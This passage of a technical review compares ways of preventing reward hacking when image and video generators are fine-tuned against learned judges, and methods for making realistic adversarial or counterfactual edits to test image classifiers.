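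Better examples alone probably don't explain the results, because the experts also preferred the DINO version to ordinary supervised fine-tuning in more than 70% of comparisons on both criteria. The precision of all these figures is uncertain because the main text reports 12,000 judgments but the appendix describes only 300.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. Compared with the original SD3, the model trained on PickScore with the retrained judge still had better aesthetics but somewhat lower quality, and the OCR version lost some aesthetic appeal.

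The reference images also came from another generator, Qwen-Image. The judge therefore learned to tell SD3's images from Qwen-Image's, not from photographs, and its score could reward SD3 for copying Qwen-Image's flaws. This is less of a problem for adversarial edits, because researchers can use real photographs as references.

According to the appendix, the generated images outscored the references throughout training. It isn't clear whether these scores come from the updated judge. If they do, retraining the judge never removed this gap, which Adv-GRPO treats as a warning sign of reward hacking.

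### Keeping the generator close to its original version

A more common remedy leaves the judge alone and penalises the generator for moving away from its original version. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the fine-tuned generator's distribution over images, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. The best solution gives two images $a$ and $b$ the relative probability

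$$\frac{p^*(b)}{p^*(a)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} \exp\left(\frac{R(b) - R(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose image $a$ is clean and image $b$ contains an artifact that makes it 1,000 times rarer than $a$ in the original generator's output. The judge wrongly scores $b$ one point higher. With $\beta = 0.2$, the exponential is about 148, so $b$ is still about seven times rarer than $a$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is about 22,000, so $b$ becomes 22 times more common than $a$.

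The KL penalty depends only on how common an image was before optimisation, so the formula would give the same result if $b$ were rare because it was unusually good. A setting strong enough to suppress rare artifacts therefore also suppresses equally rare improvements. The closeness term in an adversarial edit already imposes a similar restriction, because it penalises visible changes and artifacts alike.

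Mao and colleagues found the KL penalty hard to set, because strong penalties restricted training and weak ones didn't stop reward hacking. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84 and an OCR accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.91 for Adv-GRPO. But a lower PickScore doesn't prove that the images were worse, since PickScore is the measure the generator was exploiting. The evidence that they looked worse consists of example pictures.

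A fairer test would compare methods at the same reward, since reward hacking gets worse as optimisation continues. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares methods this way and also tests several KL penalty strengths. The Adv-GRPO study reports only one KL result, so it doesn't show whether a better setting would have closed the gap.

*dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a more favourable result for the KL penalty. A generator trained to include the requested objects did significantly better on most other rewards with a penalty of strength 0.01 than without one. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the penalty slows the growth of the reward, and combines several rewards instead. When its generator was trained only on a reward for including the right objects, it often left out the background.

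He and colleagues apply the penalty selectively. For each image, they calculate the share of the batch that it beats according to the reward model used in training, and then the same share according to two other reward models. If the first share is much higher than the average of the other two, they treat the high score as suspicious. They report that penalising only the most suspicious 10% or so of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. They also periodically replace the original generator in the penalty with a recent copy, so that the penalty doesn't hold back useful progress.

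This selective penalty relies on different judges having different blind spots, as detectors with different architectures did on generated faces. An artifact that all three reward models overrate would cause no disagreement, so it would go unpenalised. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists another variant, DDRL, which measures the generator's distance from the training data instead of from the original generator.

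### Fixed and updated judges trained on the same images

The 2026 follow-ups test related methods rather than repeating the Adv-GRPO experiment. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of updating. It fine-tunes FLUX, a text-to-image generator, using 13,000 reference images made by Google's Gemini. In one version, the judge was a reward model that was trained to prefer the reference images to FLUX's own output and then frozen. In another, the judge was a discriminator that learned from the same reference images and kept learning from FLUX's newest images. In both versions, the generator received gradients through the judge.

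| Judge | Step | Following the text (UniGen-Bench) | Predicted human preference (HPSv3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | – | 51.8 | 8.7 |
| Fixed | 50 | 59.8 | 10.2 |
| Fixed | 400 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| Updated | 400 | 62.2 | 10.8 |
| Updated | 800 | 63.4 | 11.2 |

With the fixed judge, the reward rose during training while the other measures eventually fell, which is reward hacking. With the updated judge, both measures were still rising at step 800. Ma and colleagues also started from a generator already fine-tuned on the reference images and kept mixing those images into training, which may explain some of the stability. Both measures in the table were scored automatically, not by people.

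The team also tried a version in which the generator received only the discriminator's scores. This version did better at first, reaching 64.8 and 11.4 by step 400, but collapsed in longer training, while the version with gradients stayed stable. Access to the discriminator's gradients therefore seems to have made training safer in this case. Ma and colleagues suggest that a gradient carries more information about how to change an image than a single score.

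*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from IMAGINE's) extended the idea behind Adv-GRPO to generators that produce an image in two or four steps. Its discriminator scores the noisy intermediate images as well as the finished ones, and keeps learning during training. The scores were unstable early on, so the team began with frequent updates from a different loss and delayed the full use of the scores. FAIL similarly trained its discriminator for 25 steps before changing the generator. A discriminator that learns during a single adversarial edit would probably also need some training before its scores are fully used, since it would have little time and only one photograph's edits to learn from.

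### When the updated judge also fails

The clearest failure of updating comes from *CoRe*, the video study in which output blurred within about 15 steps when the judge was fixed. Zhaolong Su and colleagues also trained generators to reach a fixed target score from a judge they kept updating on the newest videos. They ran this experiment at two learning rates.

| Training | Step | Motion | Image quality | Average of six measures |
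|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Updated judge, faster learning | 350 | 83.7 | 62.7 | 82.0 |
| Updated judge, faster learning | 450 | 16.7 | 57.6 | 71.9 |
| Updated judge, slower learning | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Updated judge, slower learning | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| Full CoRe method | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

Motion increased at first, but the videos later became almost static. Other measures improved as this happened, because a still video is perfectly consistent from one frame to the next.

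The target score explains much of the failure. The judge scored both real and generated videos at about 0.55, but the target was 0.9. The generator never reached that target, so every training step pushed for a higher score, even when its videos already scored as well as real ones.

CoRe instead compares each generated video with a real one for the same text. With the judge's raw scores written as $\ell$, the generator's loss is

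$$\max\big(0,\; \ell(x_{\text{real}}) - \ell(x_{\text{gen}})\big)$$

which is zero once the generated video scores as high as the real one. This happened in 44% of training steps. In runs that started from the same point and lasted 100 steps, motion fell to 56.9 with the fixed target but stayed at 69.4 with the relative one. CoRe adds a second term that pulls the judge's internal description of each generated video towards that of the real one, which raised motion by another 12 to 15 points.

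A judge that only learns to separate real videos from generated ones may rely on traces that people can't see. Su and colleagues therefore also train their judge on real videos labelled as poor, such as static or unstable ones, and teach it to score good real videos above both the poor ones and the generated ones. This extra training matters less for adversarial edits, where the discriminator is supposed to judge whether an image looks real, not whether it is a good photograph.

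The full method had not collapsed by step 600, but the slower of the two earlier runs had collapsed only by step 750, so a longer test would be more convincing. The method also may not have improved the videos overall, since the two runs in the appendix with both changes average 81.0 and 81.4 on the same six measures, no better than the original generator.

The relative target would be easy to try in an adversarial edit. With $D$ as the discriminator's score, $x$ as the photograph and $x'$ as the edit, the realism term would become

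$$r(x') = \max\big(0,\; D(x) - D(x')\big)$$

The optimiser would then gain nothing by making an edit score as more real than the original photograph. This could prevent artifacts that serve only to raise the discriminator's score, but not those it fails to detect. None of the edit studies described above tested such a limit.

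## Can artifacts be avoided without a discriminator?

Several methods produce edits with few obvious artifacts without using a discriminator. The simplest is to optimise against a robust classifier, but the edit then shows what that classifier has learned, which may differ a lot from what an ordinary one has learned. Another method filters the edit through a diffusion model. This leaves the target classifier unchanged, and the filtered edit usually still changes the classifier's answer, but the filter can hide patterns that the classifier uses. None of the studies behind these methods compares them with a discriminator on the same photographs and classifier.

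### Optimising against a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated pictures using only a robust classifier. They used activation maximisation, which raises the score for a chosen class by gradient descent. This produced recognisable objects rather than the false texture and stray parts that an ordinary classifier tends to produce. The same procedure could fill in missing regions, sharpen low-resolution images, and turn one kind of image into another.

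The difference comes from adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the loss on each image as it is, while adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

In the earlier linear example, an attacker who can move every coordinate by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon$ through the visible attribute, but by $200\epsilon$ through the 10,000 faint textures. Adversarial training therefore strongly pushes the classifier to rely less on the textures. Once their weights are small enough, the optimiser makes changes that people can see when it follows the gradient.

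Real classifiers are more complicated, and *MAGIC* (2022) describes two of the explanations researchers have proposed. One is that adversarial training makes a classifier learn higher-level features, so its activations contain enough information to reconstruct an image. The other is that adversarial training keeps the classifier's gradients closer to the directions in which real images vary.

Using a robust classifier doesn't help someone who is testing an ordinary one, because the clearer pictures show what the replacement has learned. If the original relied on faint textures, adversarial training has removed the fault the tester wanted to find. The replacement is usually less accurate too, as it was in Dunn and colleagues' tests. *MAGIC* reduces this loss with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller perturbations, but this still replaces the classifier being tested.

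### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

A robust classifier can also guide a diffusion model. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a robust classifier's gradients gave better images than an ordinary classifier's. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, combined the two kinds of classifier to make counterfactual edits for any ImageNet classifier, robust or not.

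DVCE adds noise to a photograph up to the halfway point of a 200-step diffusion process, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. At each step, it nudges the image towards the intended class and back towards the original photograph. The diffusion model has no information about classes, so the features of the new class have to come from a classifier.

When only an ordinary classifier called Swin guided the edits, the pictures hardly changed. In one attempt to turn a ladybug into a weevil, Swin's confidence in "weevil" reached 99% without any meaningful visible change, so the diffusion model alone didn't prevent an artifact.

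DVCE therefore uses two gradients. Let $v$ be the gradient of the target classifier's log-probability for the intended class, and $w$ the same gradient for a robust classifier. The method projects $w$ onto a cone containing every direction within $\alpha = 30°$ of $v$:

$$P(w) = \begin{cases} w & \text{if } w \text{ lies within } \alpha \text{ of } v \\ \langle u, w \rangle\, u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

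$$u = \sin(\alpha)\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|} + \cos(\alpha)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. DVCE follows the robust classifier when the two classifiers roughly agree, and otherwise follows $u$, the direction within the cone closest to $w$. A small enough step along $u$ still raises the target classifier's score if the two gradients are less than 120° apart.

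The formula also shows how much each classifier contributes. When the gradients are more than 30° apart, the step has a component of $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$ along the target classifier's gradient and $\sin 30° = 0.5$ at right angles to it, in a direction determined by the robust classifier. The target classifier therefore supplies 75% of the step's squared length. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* claims that DVCE's edit comes mainly from the robust classifier when the two disagree, which is wrong as measured by the length of the step.

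It may still be right about what people see. Swin's gradient alone hardly changed the picture, so most of the visible change probably comes from the robust classifier's gradient, despite its smaller share. The target classifier has some influence, since edits for three ordinary classifiers differed even though all three used the same robust helper. When the method changed one kind of building into another, for example, the roofs and towers differed with each classifier. But the evidence for this consists of example pictures. A useful control would be to make edits with the robust gradient alone and measure how often they change the ordinary classifier's prediction. If they usually do, we can learn little about that classifier in particular from the method's edits.

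Most of the study's measurements use a robust target classifier, which doesn't need the cone. The study compared DVCE with Blended Diffusion, an earlier diffusion method, and with a method that adjusts the pixels directly and relies on the robust classifier for realism. Twenty people judged the edits.

| Method | Average confidence in the new class | FID | Changes judged meaningful | Images judged realistic |
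|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 93.2% | 17.6 | 62.0% | 34.7% |
| Pixels only | 94.5% | 25.6 | 48.4% | 24.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 82.5% | 27.9 | 38.7% | 52.2% |

Some of the pixel-based edits contained visible artifacts, so a robust classifier doesn't guarantee an image without them. Adding a diffusion model helped, but people still judged only about a third of the DVCE images realistic. Blended Diffusion scored higher on realism, partly because an image could count as realistic without showing the new class.

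*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* later tested DVCE with the cone on an ordinary Swin classifier. DVCE changed the classifier's answer for 83% of images in one pair of classes and for all images in two other pairs. But the edits had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.30 to 0.38, where identical images score 1. DVCE was a competitor to the paper's own method, so the tests may not have used the best settings for it.

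### Filtering the edit through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoided the robust classifier altogether. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but passes the image through a diffusion model before it reaches the classifier. The first step is to find

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(C(F_\tau(x')), t\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x)$$

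where $F_\tau$ is the filter. It starts by adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to the image:

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\, x' + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_\tau}\, \varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_\tau$ sets how much of the image remains after noise is added. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in detail typical of its training photographs. This mostly erases a faint adversarial pattern, so adding one does little to help the optimisation. For a similar reason, adding noise made it harder for CycleGAN to hide information. ACE uses only a little noise, 5 steps out of 50 for one face dataset, because more would change the rest of the picture.

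The image from this first step can still contain strange artifacts, because the classifier receives only the filtered version. Filtering it once more removes them but may also change things that have nothing to do with the answer, such as a person's hairstyle. The second step addresses this. ACE compares the new image with the original, marks the regions that changed most, and runs the diffusion model again while restoring the original everywhere else:

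$$x_t' = m \cdot x_t + (1 - m) \cdot x_t^{\text{orig}}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 in the regions that may change and 0 elsewhere, and $x_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original photograph with the same amount of noise as the edit.

The second step made the edits more realistic. On the faces, split FID fell from 4.63 to 3.97 for edits to smiles and from 6.71 to 4.62 for edits to age. Over 99% of the edits still changed the classifier's output. When the researchers refiltered the first-step images with the diffusion model's full set of steps, rather than the shortened set used in the attack, the success rate fell to about 93%. Some edits therefore depended on the exact filter, which suggests that an optimiser can adapt to a filter as well as to a discriminator.

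ACE also changed the classifier's choice between moving forward and slowing down for at least 99.9% of driving scenes in one collection. It did worse on ImageNet, where the rate ranged from 47% to 97% depending on the pair of classes and the distance measure. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classifiers use many factors at once, including the background.

The team also tested what they learned from the edits on real people. Many edits that turned "young" into "old" added a frown, so they photographed someone before and after frowning, and the classifier's prediction changed. Other edits suggested that the classifier treats high cheekbones as a sign of smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. Like the paste test, these checks reproduce the change seen in the edits without the optimised pixels.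 They are convincing evidence that the classifier responds to frowns and cheekbones, although each involved only one example.

ACE doesn't change the target classifier's weights, so its edits reflect that classifier more directly than edits made with a robust helper. But the optimiser attacks the classifier and the filter together, so if the classifier also relies on a faint texture that the filter removes, the edit won't show it. Ilyas and colleagues raised this objection to explanations that filter out patterns people find meaningless.

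### Two methods from 2025

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* proposes ECED, which also works without a robust classifier. It first makes a heat map of the pixels that support the original class and allows changes only in the most important region. It then adjusts Stable Diffusion's latent code inside that region to raise the target classifier's score for the new class. The rest of the picture stays nearly the same.

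The paper proves that ignoring the gradient outside the region still leaves a direction within 90° of the full gradient. This is true of any gradient with some entries set to zero, as long as a nonzero entry remains. The proof shows that a small step will still move the classifier towards the new class, but not that the change will mean anything to a person.

A bigger problem is that ECED gives Stable Diffusion a text prompt naming the new class, such as "a photo of a cheetah". The spots on an edited cougar may therefore come from what Stable Diffusion learned about cheetahs rather than from the classifier. The ECED paper makes much the same criticism of DVCE's robust helper. The prompt may have little influence, because the generator removes only a small amount of noise at a time. But the paper doesn't test the method without the prompt, or with the prompt but no classifier, so it can't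 separate the prompt's effect from the classifier's.

The paper uses heat maps to check that the classifier relies on the edited parts, but a heat map shows only where the classifier responds. If an edited cat face contained adversarial texture, the heat map would still highlight the face.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, start from ACE and try to prevent a different kind of unwanted change. When ACE made women look older, it sometimes added dark patches to their chins. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the link between beards and age in pictures of men. Their method, CECAS, divides the classifier's internal features into causal ones, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which only happen to accompany it. A second network learns to predict the label from the spurious features, and the edit minimises

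$$\ell\big(C(F(x')), t\big) + \alpha\, L_S(z, z')$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the second network's outputs for the original and the edit, and $L_S$ penalises a difference between them.

This can make an edit look more sensible, but it may make the explanation less accurate. If the classifier treats a dark chin as a sign of age, the patches show a real fault. Qiao and colleagues accept that the classifier may rely on such features, but argue that changing them rarely gives a useful explanation. They found that the edits changed fewer of the classifier's answers as $\alpha$ increased, which they take to mean that many of the successful edits used spurious shortcuts. Someone looking for a classifier's mistakes would want to see those shortcuts.

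Both papers report better results than ACE. The table shows how often each method changed a ResNet50 classifier's prediction on three pairs of ImageNet classes.

| Classes | ACE, in its own paper | ACE, as rerun by Qiao and colleagues | CECAS | ECED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47% or 81% | 77% | 93% | 98.5% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77% or 95% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 85% or 97% | 80% | 83% | 100% |

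The two figures for ACE come from different distance measures. CECAS beats the better version of ACE on two pairs and loses on the third. The figures for CECAS and the rerun are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each pair may have involved as few as 30 images, in which case the difference between 80% and 83% is one image.

Qiao and colleagues found that ACE changed the classifier's answer for 77.5% of smile edits and 63.5% of age edits on a collection of high-resolution faces, compared with 97.9% and 96.2% for CECAS. Jeanneret and colleagues reported at least 95% for ACE on the same collection. Qiao and colleagues may have rerun ACE with worse settings, so CECAS's advantage is uncertain.

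GPT-4o gave CECAS higher ratings than ACE on seven of eight collections. However, one criterion in its instructions was whether the changes were causally relevant, which favours CECAS because it was designed around that idea. On ImageNet, Qiao and colleagues themselves couldn't see a difference between the two methods' edits.

### Moving latent codes without a classifier

Another option is to remove the classifier from the objective. *Wasserstein Loss for Semantic Editing in the Latent Space of GANs* (Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues, 2023) examines an earlier method that learns to change a StyleGAN2 latent code so that a classifier detects a new attribute, such as glasses. This classifier works on the codes instead of the images. Without further limits, the method moved codes far from those of real faces, and the images became unrealistic.

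The standard fix is to penalise the length of the change, which is also a common way to keep adversarial edits small. This worked on faces but caused a different failure on pictures of several handwritten digits. When the method tried to add a digit, the classifier's output indicated success, but the picture often stayed the same. The penalty kept the code close to realistic ones by turning the method into an ordinary search for adversarial examples.

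Doubinsky and colleagues instead collect the codes of images with an attribute and the codes of images without it. They then learn a transformation that moves the second group onto the first as cheaply as possible. The cost is the Wasserstein distance:

$$W = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_i - y_j\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ are the edited codes, $y_j$ are the codes of images that have the attribute, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of $x_i$ matched with $y_j$. The total is low only if the edited codes, as a group, are distributed like real codes with the attribute. Moving codes barely across a classifier's boundary doesn't make the total low, because they are still far from the real codes.

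The team then used a separate image classifier to check how often each method had actually added a digit. They considered only edit strengths at which every edit succeeded according to the latent classifier.

| Edit | Classifier-guided method | Wasserstein method |
|---|---|---|
| One digit to two | 32% | 90% |
| Two digits to three | 31% | 95% |
| Three digits to four | 64% | 99% |

On faces, where the classifier-guided method rarely produced adversarial edits, the Wasserstein method did about equally well. It seems to help most where the closeness term would otherwise favour artifacts.

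However, the method learns what an attribute looks like, not what would change a particular classifier's answer. Testing a classifier would require making many edits and checking which ones the classifier gets wrong. Like edits limited to attributes chosen in advance, the method needs labelled images and can't reveal a failure nobody thought to list. Adding the target classifier's loss would direct the search but could also bring the artifacts back.

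### Training the classifier on latent codes

Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, keep a classifier in the objective but train it on latent codes instead of images. They first tried the usual approaches on handwritten digits. Changing the pixels of a 5 until an adversarially trained classifier labelled it "1" gave a noisy image that resembled no digit. Searching the latent codes of a variational autoencoder gave a cleaner image, but it was an arbitrary symbol that the classifier labelled "1" with at least 99% confidence, and averaging over 50 classifiers barely helped.

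To find out why, the researchers moved in a straight line between the codes of two digits and recorded the classifiers' predictions. Classifiers trained on images switched abruptly from one digit to the other, while those trained on codes changed more gradually. When the switch is abrupt, the search can reach 99% confidence just after crossing the boundary and stop before the image looks like the new digit. A more gradual change makes the search go further before it reaches that confidence.

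Clarity uses several classifiers $C_m$ trained on latent codes and minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell\big(C_m(z'), t\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z')$$

With a single classifier, the edited 5 was still ambiguous, but with the full set it looked like a 1. The gradient is also up to ten times faster to compute, because it doesn't have to pass through the generator.

Training on latent codes isn't enough to prevent artifacts. Doubinsky and colleagues' classifier also worked on codes, and their digit edits failed. Clarity's codes had only 16 numbers, far fewer than StyleGAN2's, which left much less room for hidden patterns. Clarity's adversarial training and multiple classifiers may also have helped.

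With Clarity, accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to 96%. The method also can't be used to explain an existing classifier, because it has to train its own. The evidence that its edits look better consists mainly of example pictures, and Theobald and colleagues call their results on faces preliminary.

### Redefining closeness

Doubinsky and colleagues' digit edits show that a small distance doesn't guarantee a meaningful change. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, replace the distance with a probability distribution that describes which images a person would consider to have the same meaning. An ordinary distance penalty is already a simple case. Minimising $\lambda\, d(x, x')$ is equivalent to maximising the logarithm of a probability proportional to

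$$e^{-\lambda\, d(x, x')}$$

This treats every change of the same length as equally acceptable. A better distribution could, for example, give a high probability to a slightly tilted 7, even though many of its pixels have changed, and a low probability to a 7 covered in faint noise.

The resulting method, AdvPP, makes large changes to the pixels while preserving the image's overall meaning. Zhang and colleagues report that it fooled defended classifiers more often than earlier attacks and that people found the changes hard to detect. Hard-to-detect changes are useful to an attacker but less useful to a tester, who needs changes that people can see and name. Like a discriminator, a learned distribution could have blind spots.

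### How these methods compare with a discriminator

The table lists the main methods alongside Adversarial Pivotal Tuning, which uses a frozen discriminator, and AdvGAN, which co-trains one. The studies used different images, classifiers and definitions of success, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Does the edit reflect the target classifier? | Reported result | What someone has to train |
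|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | Only if the target is robust | 94.5% average confidence in the new class | A robust classifier |
| DVCE with the cone | Partly, because a robust classifier also contributes | Changed 83% to 100% of answers on ImageNet pairs | A robust classifier and a diffusion model |
| ACE | Yes, except for patterns the filter removes | Changed 47% to 97% of answers on ImageNet pairs | A diffusion model |
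| ECED | Unclear, because of the text prompt | Changed 98.5% to 100% of answers on ImageNet pairs | Little, since Stable Diffusion already exists |
| CECAS | Yes, except for features it treats as spurious | Changed 83% to 100% of answers on ImageNet pairs | A diffusion model and two small networks |
| Wasserstein method | No | Added a digit in 90% to 99% of cases | A GAN and a transformation for each attribute |
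| Clarity | Yes, but only its own classifier | Mostly example pictures | An autoencoder and new classifiers |
| Adversarial Pivotal Tuning | Yes, except for patterns the discriminator penalises | Lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 77.1% to 57.7% | A GAN, including its discriminator |
| AdvGAN | Yes, with the same exception | Fooled a digit classifier 98.3% of the time | A generator and discriminator for each target |

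The counterfactual methods have high success rates partly because their task is easier. ACE succeeds if it turns a cougar into a convincing cheetah, which the classifier should then label as a cheetah. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning has to make the classifier mislabel an image that people still see as a cougar. A robust classifier's gradient is a poor guide for that task, because it pushes the image towards something people would also call a cheetah. A diffusion filter seems easier to adapt, but it would need a limit that keeps the original animal recognisable.

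A discriminator restricts the search by scoring each edit, but an optimiser can raise that score with patterns that only the discriminator rates as real. A filter removes many faint patterns before they reach the classifier, and it has no score to raise. Some patterns could still get through, since the optimiser also follows the gradient through the filter.

The filter is also easier to reuse. One diffusion model works for any classifier of similar images, while a co-trained discriminator usually has to be retrained with a new generator for each target. But each edit is slow. ECED reports 52 seconds for DVCE, 150 for its own method and 184 for ACE, while Adversarial Pivotal Tuning takes about five minutes. A generator trained in advance, like Zhao's, is far faster, but it edits much simpler images. A better search method, such as CMA-ES, needs no extra network and could be combined with any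 of these approaches that search for each edit separately.

A direct comparison would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could replace the discriminator in Adversarial Pivotal Tuning with ACE's filter, then use the original and modified versions to edit the same photographs against the same classifier. They would need to compare the two versions at equal success rates and ask people who didn't know which version had made each edit what had changed.
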